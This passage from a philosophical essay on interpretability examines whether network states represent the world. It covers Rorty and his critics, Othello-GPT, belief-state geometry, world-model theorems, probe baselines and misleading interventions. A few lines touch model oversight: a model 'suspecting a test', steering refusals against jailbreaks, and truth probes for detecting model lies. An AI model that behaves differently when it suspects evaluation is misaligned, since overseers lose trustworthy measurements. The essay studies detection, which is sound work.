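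In 2000 Bjørn Ramberg showed how to keep the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy without ranking physics above everything else. On his account, underdetermination occurs when two theories in the same vocabulary fit the relevant evidence equally well. Indeterminacy occurs when two vocabularies are in some sense about the same things, but choosing a theory in one does not settle which theory to choose in the other. Rydenfelt suggests adding that neither vocabulary need be mistaken.

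For a network, this means a complete account of its weights might not determine a single account of what it represents, yet the representations could still be as real as the weights. Ramberg points out that Davidson came to think other natural sciences stand in this relation to physics too. Physics doesn't require biologists to count cells, but they don't doubt that cells exist. So we should not doubt that features exist just because the weights don't determine how to describe them.

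But Ramberg's distinction doesn't help much with the market-stall network that had learned only a ratio. Its two possible thought logs are both written in the vocabulary of belief and desire, and they contradict each other. The distinction explains why the weights don't determine which log is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

Replying to Ramberg, Rorty wrote that the pattern we pick out by talking about positrons is no more real than the one the Greeks picked out by talking about Zeus. In his view, talking about positrons is only more useful for human happiness. Rydenfelt objects that this separates the choice of a vocabulary too sharply from the choice of a theory. Quine had also compared physical objects with Homer's gods and called both posits, but he thought believing in the gods was a scientific error because talk of physical objects had organised experience better.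 If usefulness includes predictive success, evidence bears on which vocabulary to use as well as on which claims to make in it.

The history of interpretability supports Rydenfelt. Researchers went from talking about neurons to talking about directions largely because of what they had found in networks, so it would be strange to call this a change of tools and deny that they had learned something.

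### Whether tools work because of how things are

An obvious objection to Rorty is that if vocabularies are tools, something about the world must explain why some of them work. A hammer, for example, drives in nails because its head is hard and heavy.

Rorty could accept this. The explanation is in terms of steel, wood and momentum, and we can test each part of it. Saying that hammers correspond to the nature of nails would add nothing. But a hammer is a poor comparison for the corridor network, because no part of a hammer changes to match the position of the nail. To explain why the network answers correctly, we have to mention the match between the unit and the robot's square. A map or a fuel gauge is a better comparison, and the natural explanation of why they work is that the map matches the road and the gauge matches the level in the tank.

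Rorty later moved some way towards his critics. In his reply to Ramberg, he said that attempts to define truth as accurate representation had failed, but that he had been wrong to infer from this that true statements don't get things right. He now held that what we talk about depends on what is useful to talk about, but that "most of what you talk about you get right". He still denied that the search for truth was distinct from the search for happiness. Rydenfelt notes that some readers took the change as a sign that he was ready to give up antirepresentationalism altogether. On the revised view, we choose to describe the corridor network by its internal representations because doing so is useful, but once we have made that choice, it is not up to us whether the unit holds the right square.

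Hilary Putnam and others argued that Rorty's position undermines itself. If no description captures how things really are, then antirepresentationalism doesn't either, and if antirepresentationalism does, it is false. Rorty replied that he was making a proposal, not reporting a discovery about language. He wanted philosophers to stop using a vocabulary he considered unproductive and see whether they missed it.

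This avoids the contradiction, but it also lets anyone who finds the old vocabulary useful decline the proposal. Interpretability researchers have a fairly good case for declining, at least for their own subject, because asking what activations represent has already helped them find faulty training data.

Rorty wanted philosophers to judge views by their effects on culture and politics, and he recommended that they stop analysing experience. Waterton also uses that test against Rorty's recommendation. People in marginalised groups sometimes lack words for what happens to them, and we can describe that situation only if we can contrast their experience with the language available to them. Something similar may be true of networks, although Waterton does not discuss them. If training has produced a state that matches no English word, researchers need some notion of what the state is like apart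 from their labels in order to say that the labels fail to capture it.

### Price's two notions of representation

Huw Price, in *Two Readings of Representationalism*, is more sympathetic to Rorty than most analytic philosophers. He agrees that we should give up what he calls Representationalism with a capital R, which treats language as a matching game between statements and facts. But he has developed an alternative that keeps the word "representation" and separates two things it can mean.

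In one sense, a state represents whatever it tracks in the environment, as a fuel gauge tracks the level of petrol. In the other, something represents because of its role in inference. "Seven is prime" represents in the second sense, since we assert it, deny it and draw conclusions from it, but nothing in our surroundings varies with whether seven is prime. Price thinks philosophers go wrong when they assume that the two senses must coincide. For example, they notice that people argue about right and wrong, and then look for something in the world that moral statements track.

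Probes mostly test for tracking. A direction can pass every such test without playing a role in anything like inference. A network may also need states for "not" or "because" that don't track anything outside the text. A researcher who looked for a property in the world corresponding to each of these states would make the mistake Price describes.

Price's distinction may also account for some cases that look indeterminate. In the small model discussed earlier, the number state takes its plural value when the model reads "The bus". The state tracks the letter "s", but the later layers respond as they should to a plural subject, by favouring "bark" over "barks". There may be no single thing that the state represents, but we can say fairly clearly what it tracks and what role it has. This use of the distinction goes beyond anything Price says, and it stretches his second notion, since choosing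 a verb form is hardly an inference. It would also leave teleosemanticists unsatisfied, because they want to know whether the state misrepresents the bus.

### Brandom on error

Robert Brandom, a student of Rorty's, tried to rebuild the concept of representation from social practice instead of abandoning it. *Making It Explicit* (1994) starts from people who make claims, ask one another for reasons and keep track of one another's commitments. Suppose Ann hears the plumber at the door and thinks he is a burglar. We can say that Ann believes *of the plumber* that he is a burglar. Ann wouldn't say this, because "the plumber" is our description and "a burglar" is hers. For Brandom, we say what a belief is about so that we can combine someone else's commitments with our own view of the facts and say where she has gone wrong.

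Claims about misrepresentation in networks have the same form. A researcher who says that a model takes "bus", a singular noun, to be plural supplies the description "a singular noun" herself. This helps explain why Harding's tests needed a standard of correctness from outside the network. But Brandom's account applies only to those who can undertake commitments, so it doesn't cover a direction in activation space, though it might arguably cover a chatbot that defends its answers.

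Rorty admired Brandom's project but worried that it gave the old vocabulary back to his opponents. Ramberg persuaded him that one part of that vocabulary, which Ramberg called the vocabulary of agency, is special. Ramberg argued that we can treat someone as describing the world only if we treat her as someone who can make mistakes and correct them. Rorty agreed and went further, calling this vocabulary inescapable because an utterance counts as a description only among people who hold one another to rules.

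We cannot talk about one another without treating claims as right or wrong. A researcher's statement that a direction tracks grammatical number is a description only because her colleagues can tell her that she is wrong. But she can describe everything the network does as arithmetic, so she does not have to say that its states are ever in error.

Ramberg valued the vocabulary of agency because it discourages us from treating people as objects to predict and control. Interpretability researchers, however, use words like "suspects" and "plans" to predict and control models. Rydenfelt thinks that prediction need not spoil such a vocabulary, and that its value depends on which causal patterns it helps us trace. By that standard, it is worth saying that a model suspects a test if the word picks out a pattern that runs from signs of a test to changes in what the model does. Researchers would then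 need evidence that the suspicion affects the model's behavior, as well as evidence that it shows up in a verbalizer's texts.

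## What a network's own predictive success shows

Rorty asked whether accurate representation explains success. Many people reason in the opposite direction and treat a network's success at prediction as evidence that it represents the world. Part of this inference is valid, but that part establishes much less than Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed in 2023. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

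### What a good predictor has to distinguish

Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 after one history (the text so far) and 0.2 after another. A network computes each prediction from its final activation, so if both histories led to the same activation, they would also lead to the same prediction. If the histories are equally common, the best single prediction is 0.55, which has an average loss of about 0.99 bits, compared with 0.60 for a network that gives the right probability each time. Any network whose average loss on these histories is below 0.99 bits must therefore have a different final activation for each.

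The same argument works for any two histories x and y. Let h(x) be the final activation after x, and let g be the last step, which turns activations into predictions. If the true probabilities of some token after x and after y differ by D, and the network's predictions are both off by less than D/2, then

g(h(x)) ≠ g(h(y)), and therefore h(x) ≠ h(y)

Some histories give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a process that prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss, and repeats this forever. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can work out that the coin toss comes next. A reader who sees "10" can't tell which of the two digits was the coin toss. After either sequence, the next digit is equally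 likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the sequences become "010" and "100", and the digit after that must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

A recurrent network carries forward a single state from token to token, so it must distinguish "01" from "10" even though both lead to the same prediction for the next digit. A transformer doesn't have to, because it can recompute the difference from the earlier digits when it processes the next one. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that a transformer's layers hold, at each position, everything relevant to the whole future.

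None of this determines what the activations are about. We could describe the state that follows "01" as "the last two digits were 0 and 1", "a coin toss comes next" or "the digit after next is 0". In this process, all three descriptions are true of exactly the same histories, so a network that separates those histories from the rest fits all three equally well.

An ideal predictor of a process like this one would keep a probability for each stage the process might have reached. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. They trained small transformers on artificial processes and used linear regression to map the activations to the ideal predictor's belief states. For one process, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the mapped activations formed nearly the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which activation, the regression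 put every point in the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

A second process generates two random bits and then their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction, but the transformer kept distinctions between them that this prediction did not require. The transformer's layers together contained all 36 states, though no single layer did. Distances between the mapped activations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and only loosely followed differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

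This geometry results from training as well as the task. Another researcher has since set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Infinitely many hidden processes could also have produced the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues compared the activations with the smallest one. They used vocabularies of two or three tokens and did not test whether the networks use the belief states to update their predictions.

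### Agents that can pursue many goals

Networks can succeed at achieving goals as well as at prediction. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can behave intelligently without an internal model, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents cannot do this. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term "world model" for video generators, simulators and much else. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of approximately correct probabilities for how each action changes the state of the environment.

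Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must also accept instructions with many steps and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

In the proof, the agent chooses between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.7. Researchers ask the robot to achieve one of two goals over its next ten pushes, either "the door opens at most k times" or "the door opens more than k times", and to indicate its choice with its first move. The second goal is more likely to succeed when k is 6 (65%), and the first when k is 7 (62%). A competent robot therefore switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches 7, so the researchers can infer that the probability is about 7/10 without looking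 inside the robot.

In general, if the true probability is p and the agent can handle goals with n steps, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Even if an agent succeeds only half as often as possible on goals with 101 steps, an observer can use its behavior to estimate a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. But the behavior of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing, and Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent needs no world model.

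Later work has extended the theorem and questioned its assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved versions for agents that act partly at random, that see only part of the state, or that can achieve fewer kinds of goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, objected that real agents are not general in the required sense. They proved that, in a simple class of agents, every imperfect agent falls below any fixed standard of success on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For example, an agent that uses websites might be reliable about what happens when it logs in but wrong about much else. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the behaviour of agents that maximise a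 single reward contains only part of the information about their surroundings.

The theorem is about behaviour, so if two agents always make the same choices, both contain a world model or neither does, even if one looks up every move in an enormous table. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown that an agent uses the model, for example to plan. The theorem also assumes an answer to what the model represents, because the researchers state the goals in terms of doors and pushes. It adds to the argument about prediction by showing that the necessary distinctions can be quantitative and very detailed.

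### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello-GPT is the network that researchers have searched most thoroughly for a world model. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network, a transformer, on 20 million lists of random legal moves, written in the form "E3", without giving it the board or the rules.

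After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before. It had not simply memorised games, since another version trained without any game that opened with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68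 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors per position.

Li et al. (2023) concluded that a network trained to predict legal Othello moves represents the board in a nonlinear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then reported a linear representation that the earlier probes had missed. The earlier probes had classified discs as black or white. The new ones classified them as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), and were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. This has the same form as XOR, which no linear probe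 can compute from its two inputs.

The labels "black" and "mine" fit the network's outputs equally well, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. On Black's turn, flipping a disc from black to white is also the same change as flipping it from mine to yours. The activations support "mine", because the same direction corresponds to black discs on Black's turn and white discs on White's. This internal evidence distinguishes two readings that fit the same behaviour. However, it does not distinguish "E3 holds my disc" from a description of E3 purely in terms of how lists of moves can continue, and the network only ever received lists of moves.

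Other researchers have obtained similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (a 2023 case study) reports that linear probes succeed even on a network with one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven families of language models and found further support for the hypothesis. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the interventions that the representation of the board "causally determines the model's outputs".

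Richens and colleagues worry that this kind of evidence is circular, because assuming that a network will respond consistently when researchers change its world model comes close to assuming that it has one. But Li and colleagues did not assume a consistent response. The altered board could have left the network's predictions unchanged, and the errors would then have stayed near 2.68.

A different challenge concerns how the network computes the board. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found neurons that follow local rules. For example, if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours, so it must sometimes be wrong. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues searched for such rules by fitting each neuron with a decision tree at most four yes-or-no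 questions deep. In one layer, these trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well.

They also ablated the neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs. On squares away from the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions their rules describe. But in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must also have other methods.

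These local rules are compatible with a representation of the board, since the network uses some of them to work out the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it cannot replay the moves one after another and must take shortcuts. A more serious complication is that from about the middle of the game, and more often towards the end, the network sometimes identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can first be decoded correctly. But altering the board representation still changes the predictions in late positions, so the network seems to have at least two methods, and a correct prediction doesn't show which of them produced it.

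### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also predict well without the theory a physicist would use. Suppose a planet moves in a circle around its star, covering 60 degrees between observations. With the star at (0, 0), the planet's next position equals its current position minus its previous one. If it was at (1, 0) and is now at (0.5, 0.87), it will next be at (−0.5, 0.87). For other angles, the rule first multiplies the current position by a fixed number. The rule gives exact predictions without using mass or force.

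A network that predicts many such systems must distinguish slow planets from fast ones. At a given distance, a planet moves faster if its star is heavier, so a state that tracks the planet's speed also tracks the star's mass. The network needs such a state to predict well, but that doesn't make the state a representation of mass.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated millions of solar systems and trained the network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.9% of the variation in new systems. They then trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the force on each planet. If the network already organised orbits by mass, distance and velocity, it should have learned the new task quickly and applied what it learned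 to new cases.

The network predicted forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that summarised its predictions, they got one with a sine inside another sine instead of Newton's inverse-square law. Different samples of solar systems produced different formulas. The researchers concluded that the network had learned shortcuts specific to its task.

They ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello. When they trained one further to output the board, it sometimes produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the right one. We should expect this if training favours the distinctions that matter for the next move. The result is consistent with the accurate probes on Othello-GPT, because a network can contain information that further training does not lead it to use.

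The same caution applies to the orbit results. Millière and Buckner warn that performance is only defeasible evidence of competence, and that poor performance can have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. The failure with forces may reflect how the network adapts to a new task more than what its states encoded before. But the changing formulas are harder to explain this way, because a network that applied one law of gravitation should not produce a different law for each sample.

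Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, asked what Newton would have discovered if he had trained a network on astronomical data and inspected its internal states. They thought he would have found hundreds of pages of numerical relationships rather than the inverse-square law. Their imagined network still has a conception of gravity, though one too long for people to use. Vafa and colleagues' result suggests that a network might instead predict orbits accurately without any single conception of gravity.

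### Equal outputs from unlike networks

As an earlier section showed, if two language models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final activations differ only by a linear map. But in 2025 Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models with almost the same probabilities can have dissimilar representations, however small the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the standard measure of average difference) between their output distributions.

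We can see why with four words, "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus". Two models each place them at the four points of a compass and use the word's own direction for its output weights:

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | cat | dog | car | bus |
| Second model | cat | car | dog | bus |

When the next word should be "cat", both models produce an activation of length 10 pointing north. "Cat" then scores 10, the words to the east and west score 0, and the word to the south scores −10. Both models give "cat" a probability of about 99.99%. Their predictions differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01% among the other words, and longer activations make this difference as small as we like. But "cat" is opposite "car" in the first model and opposite "dog" in the second. A linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map turns one arrangement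 into the other.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained image classifiers. They also defined a stricter measure of the distance between output distributions, and models that are close on this measure are guaranteed to have similar representations. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer together on this measure. The result therefore shows that low loss alone does not prevent models from differing inside, but not that large models usually do.

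Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software produced variations on them. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to reproduce the same pictures, and the copies were almost perfect. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth. In the network trained to copy the skull, changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation fractured and entangled, and suspect that large models are organised this way too.

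It is unclear how far this comparison extends to large models. The trained networks had to reproduce only a single picture, so their training did not reward treating the mouth as a unit. Training on many pictures of faces is more likely to reward this. But the comparison does show that two networks can produce identical pixels when only one of them has a part that corresponds to the mouth.

### Whether success would otherwise be a miracle

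One argument is that a network's predictions could hardly be so good unless its internal states represented the world accurately. Philosophers of science have debated a similar argument about scientific theories for decades. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if our best theories were not at least roughly true.

This argument leaves out how common false but successful theories are. Suppose one theory in a thousand is true, the true theory passes every test, and 5% of the false ones pass too. About 50 false theories will pass along with the true one, so a theory that passes has only about a 2% chance of being true. Nobody knows these proportions for scientific theories, but we can begin to estimate them for networks by training many networks on the same task and examining how each one works.

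Bas van Fraassen offered another explanation of scientific success in 1980. Scientists discard theories that fail, so we should expect the surviving ones to succeed, just as we should expect surviving species of mice to run away from cats. This applies even more directly to networks, since training adjusts their weights until they predict well. But selection doesn't explain how a network predicts well, or why Othello-GPT correctly predicts moves in games that weren't in its training data. Something in its weights must apply beyond the training games, although this could be a large collection of local rules.

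Defenders of Putnam's argument therefore often rely on predictions of a new kind. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light, and Siméon Poisson showed that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Poisson thought this absurd, but the spot appeared in an experiment. The orbit network did badly by this standard, because it failed when the researchers tested it on forces. Othello-GPT did better, since it produced the right moves for boards that no legal game can reach.

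Even success of this kind is limited evidence. Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in an elastic substance filling all of space, but no such substance exists. John Worrall argued in 1989 that the structure of the theory survived, because later physicists kept Fresnel's equations and gave up his account of what was vibrating. Similarly, in the coin-toss process, good predictions determine which histories a network must separate but not how to describe them.

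The argument is also harder to apply to networks than to theories. Fresnel's theory was about light before anyone tested it, so the bright spot could count as evidence that the theory was true. With a network, we would have to infer from the same success both what its states represent and that they represent it correctly, which invites Rorty's charge of empty explanation. Li and colleagues avoided this with Othello-GPT by fitting their probes to the actual boards before checking whether changing a disc would change the predicted moves.

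## What an interpreter's predictive success shows

Researchers who interpret a network often treat successful predictions as evidence of what a state represents. Suppose a researcher labels one direction in a language model "the speaker is apologising". She can test the label in at least three ways. She can predict from the activations whether the text contains an apology, predict from the text how active the direction is, or change the activation and predict what the model will write.

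Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A probe might detect apologies by combining a hundred directions, none of which is active mainly on apologies. The interpreter could then decode apologies, but the label "apology" would not predict the activity of any single direction. A direction that is active on every apology might also have no effect on what the model writes.

### Three levels of causal claim

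The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, which Joshi and colleagues apply to interpretability. Association questions are about whether two things vary together. Intervention questions are about what happens, on average, when someone changes one of them. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level.

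Decoding apologies and predicting a direction's activity are both evidence of association, which could have a common cause. For example, an earlier layer might detect a polite tone, and this detection might both activate the direction and make the model reply soothingly. The direction's activity would then predict the reply well without influencing it.

An intervention can rule this out. If the researcher adds the direction and the model writes "That's all right" more often, she can conclude that adding it has this effect on prompts like the ones she tested. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for steering a chat model towards refusing. Success on the tested prompts does not show that steering will work on new jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what it would normally refuse.

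Averages can also hide what happens in individual cases. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful prompts before an intervention and 50 after it. The intervention may have changed nothing, or it may have turned 20 refusals into answers and 20 answers into refusals. We need counterfactual evidence to know whether it would have made the model refuse a particular prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider such evidence exceptionally difficult to obtain. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because researchers can rerun the network on the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed and to know whether the result would apply to other prompts.

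Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half, the wording could suggest more than the evidence supported, for example when a paper describes some components as *the* circuit for a task after showing only that changing them changes the output. They accept that some of this wording is conventional in the field.

### Two labels that usually agree

How much a successful prediction shows depends on what the rival labels predict. For example, "the text contains the word 'sorry'" is a rival to "the speaker is apologising". Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences, and the two labels agree on 950. Both apply to "I'm sorry I'm late", and neither applies to "The train leaves at six". The other 50 include "Please forgive me for breaking your vase", an apology without the word "sorry", and "She was sorry to see him go", which has the word but is not an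 apology.

Suppose that the direction matches the correct label 90% of the time, whichever label that is, and that its errors are independent. On the 50 sentences, it matches "apologising" 45 times and "sorry" five times. The probability of exactly these results is 0.9⁴⁵ × 0.1⁵ if "apologising" is correct and 0.1⁴⁵ × 0.9⁵ if "sorry" is. The ratio between them is

(0.9 / 0.1)⁴⁰ = 9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁸

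The 950 sentences make no difference to this ratio, because both labels give the same probability to whatever happened on them.

An ordinary accuracy score would hardly reveal the difference. If the direction matches both labels on 855 of the 950 sentences, then "apologising" is correct for 900 of the 1,000 sentences and "sorry" for 860. These scores of 90% and 86% are close, although the evidence for "apologising" is overwhelming. A researcher can therefore learn more from 50 sentences on which the labels disagree than from 10,000 on which they agree.

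The ratio of 9⁴⁰ is too high if the errors are not independent. For example, the 50 sentences might be ten sentences in five slightly different versions each, with the direction responding to all five versions alike. There are then only nine independent correct predictions and one error, so the ratio is 9⁸, or about 43 million. That is still decisive, but only between these two labels. A third label, "the speaker wants to make peace", might match 49 of the 50 sentences, and the researcher would not find out unless she thought of it.

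Some rival labels agree with "the speaker is apologising" in every possible case, for example "the speaker is apologising and seven is a prime number". However many sentences an interpreter tests, the likelihood ratio between these two labels stays at 1. Quine's proxy functions produce unlimited rivals of this kind. We can still reject them for being complicated or unnatural, but not for failing to predict.

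### Good scores from networks that learned nothing

A probe can also succeed because of what the probe itself has learned. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke gives the example of a man who cannot read German. When he looks at a German verb, his brain responds to each letter. A mind-reader who knows German could use that knowledge to combine these responses into a reliable verb detector, even though the man doesn't know which words are verbs. Similarly, an unrestricted map between a network and an algorithm can itself supply the algorithm.

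In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check for this. Researchers train one probe on a real task, such as identifying parts of speech, and another of the same design on a control task with arbitrary labels, where "dog" might always be labelled 7 and "run" always 3. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, its high score is weak evidence about the network. A simpler probe that scores 96% and 70% gives better evidence. Researchers now limit how powerful their probes are, as Goedecke notes, and check the results with interventions.

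Feature labels need a similar baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of the features, then used each label to judge whether the marked words in a passage activated the feature.

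In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained network, so a good score did not show that the network had learned anything. The test could still detect some differences. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's usual vector with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared, and in small models the trained network scored clearly higher than the random copies.

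The labels for a random network can be true. A network with random weights still turns each word into a vector and passes it through its layers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on the word "coffee". Heap and colleagues found that most features of the random networks responded to one word or a few, in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, but the scores do not measure this change.

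In a similar warning from neuroscience, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain in 2009 while showing it photographs of people. They found apparent brain activity, which disappeared once they corrected for the large number of places they had checked.

### A truth probe that ignores "not"

A probe that shows whether a model takes a statement to be true could help detect lies. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were accurate, but none of the statements contained a negation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* reports that when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated statements.

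Later work suggests one way this could happen. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a study in which Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth. One distinguishes true statements from false ones in general, while the other also depends on whether the statement is negated. A layer with two neurons can show the effect:

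| Statement | Truth value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | (1, 2) |
| Penguins can fly | false | (−1, −2) |
| Penguins cannot fly | true | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not the capital of France | false | (−1, 2) |

The first number is positive when the statement is true, and the second is positive when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. For affirmative statements the two numbers always have the same sign, so a probe trained only on those statements can classify them correctly using either number. A probe that adds the numbers and answers "true" when the total is positive classifies both affirmative statements correctly, with totals of 3 and −3, but gets both negated ones wrong, with totals of −1 and 1. A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four correctly.

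The failure of a truth probe therefore does not show that the model lacks a representation of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted any score better than chance as a success, which is a low standard for a lie detector. Friedman and Duede conclude from later studies that many worries about negation can be overcome, at least in sufficiently large models, but that there is still no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

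### Interventions that mislead

Interventions can also give the right result for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer of three neurons produces the activation (x, 0, x), where x is 1 if a text contains an apology and 0 if not, and the output is the third number plus twice the second. The first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the network relies entirely on the third.

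Suppose a researcher proposes that the direction (1, 1, 0) represents apologies. The sum of the first two numbers is x, so a probe for this direction is always right. She then takes a text without an apology, whose activation is (0, 0, 0), and adds (0.5, 0.5, 0), so that it matches a text with an apology along her direction. The output changes from 0 to 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as she predicted. Ablation also seems to confirm her proposal. Removing the direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.

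The direction passes all these tests because half of it carries information that the network ignores and the other half affects the output through a neuron that is normally inactive. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions on real networks can create illusions of this kind. The researcher could discover the mistake by copying one neuron's value at a time from a text with an apology to a text without one. Copying the first neuron's value changes nothing, and neither does copying the second's, which is 0 in both texts, but copying the third's changes the output. She could also notice that her intervention gave the second neuron a value it never has on real text.

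Conversely, a component may normally contribute to a model's output even if removing it makes no difference, because other components can compensate. Kevin Wang and colleagues found components of the language model GPT-2 that copy a name into its answer. When they disabled these, other components took over part of the job.

### Deciding what to blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that experiments never test a hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, physicists also need auxiliary assumptions, for example about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic does not determine which. Quine extended this argument beyond physics, claiming that we test our beliefs together.

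Astronomers faced this choice with two planets that strayed from their predicted paths. For Uranus, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's motion, but Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

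When a truth probe fails on negated sentences, the hypothesis is that the model represents truth. The auxiliary assumptions are that the researchers chose the right layer, a suitable type of probe and sufficiently varied training sentences. How much the failure counts against the hypothesis depends on how confident they were in these assumptions. Suppose a researcher gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the auxiliary assumptions a probability of 0.6, treats these as independent, and expects the probe to succeed only if both are true. If it fails, the probability of the hypothesis becomes

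0.8 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.62

If she had given the auxiliary assumptions a probability of 0.95, the result would have been

0.8 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

An interpreter learns little about a network from a failed test with an unreliable method. She could make such tests more informative by trying the method on a small network built to represent truth in a known way.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption can be reasonable, especially if doing so leads to a new prediction. Le Verrier used his explanation to tell astronomers where to point their telescopes. Similarly, if truth probes failed because the models were too small, the probes should do better on larger models, and the later studies suggest that they do. Blaming a new assumption after every failure without predicting anything would be making excuses. In either case, the difficulty is underdetermination, which can arise even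 when there is a fact to discover, as there was about what was pulling on Uranus.

### What a belief would have to do

Since a state can pass any single test for the wrong reason, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs.
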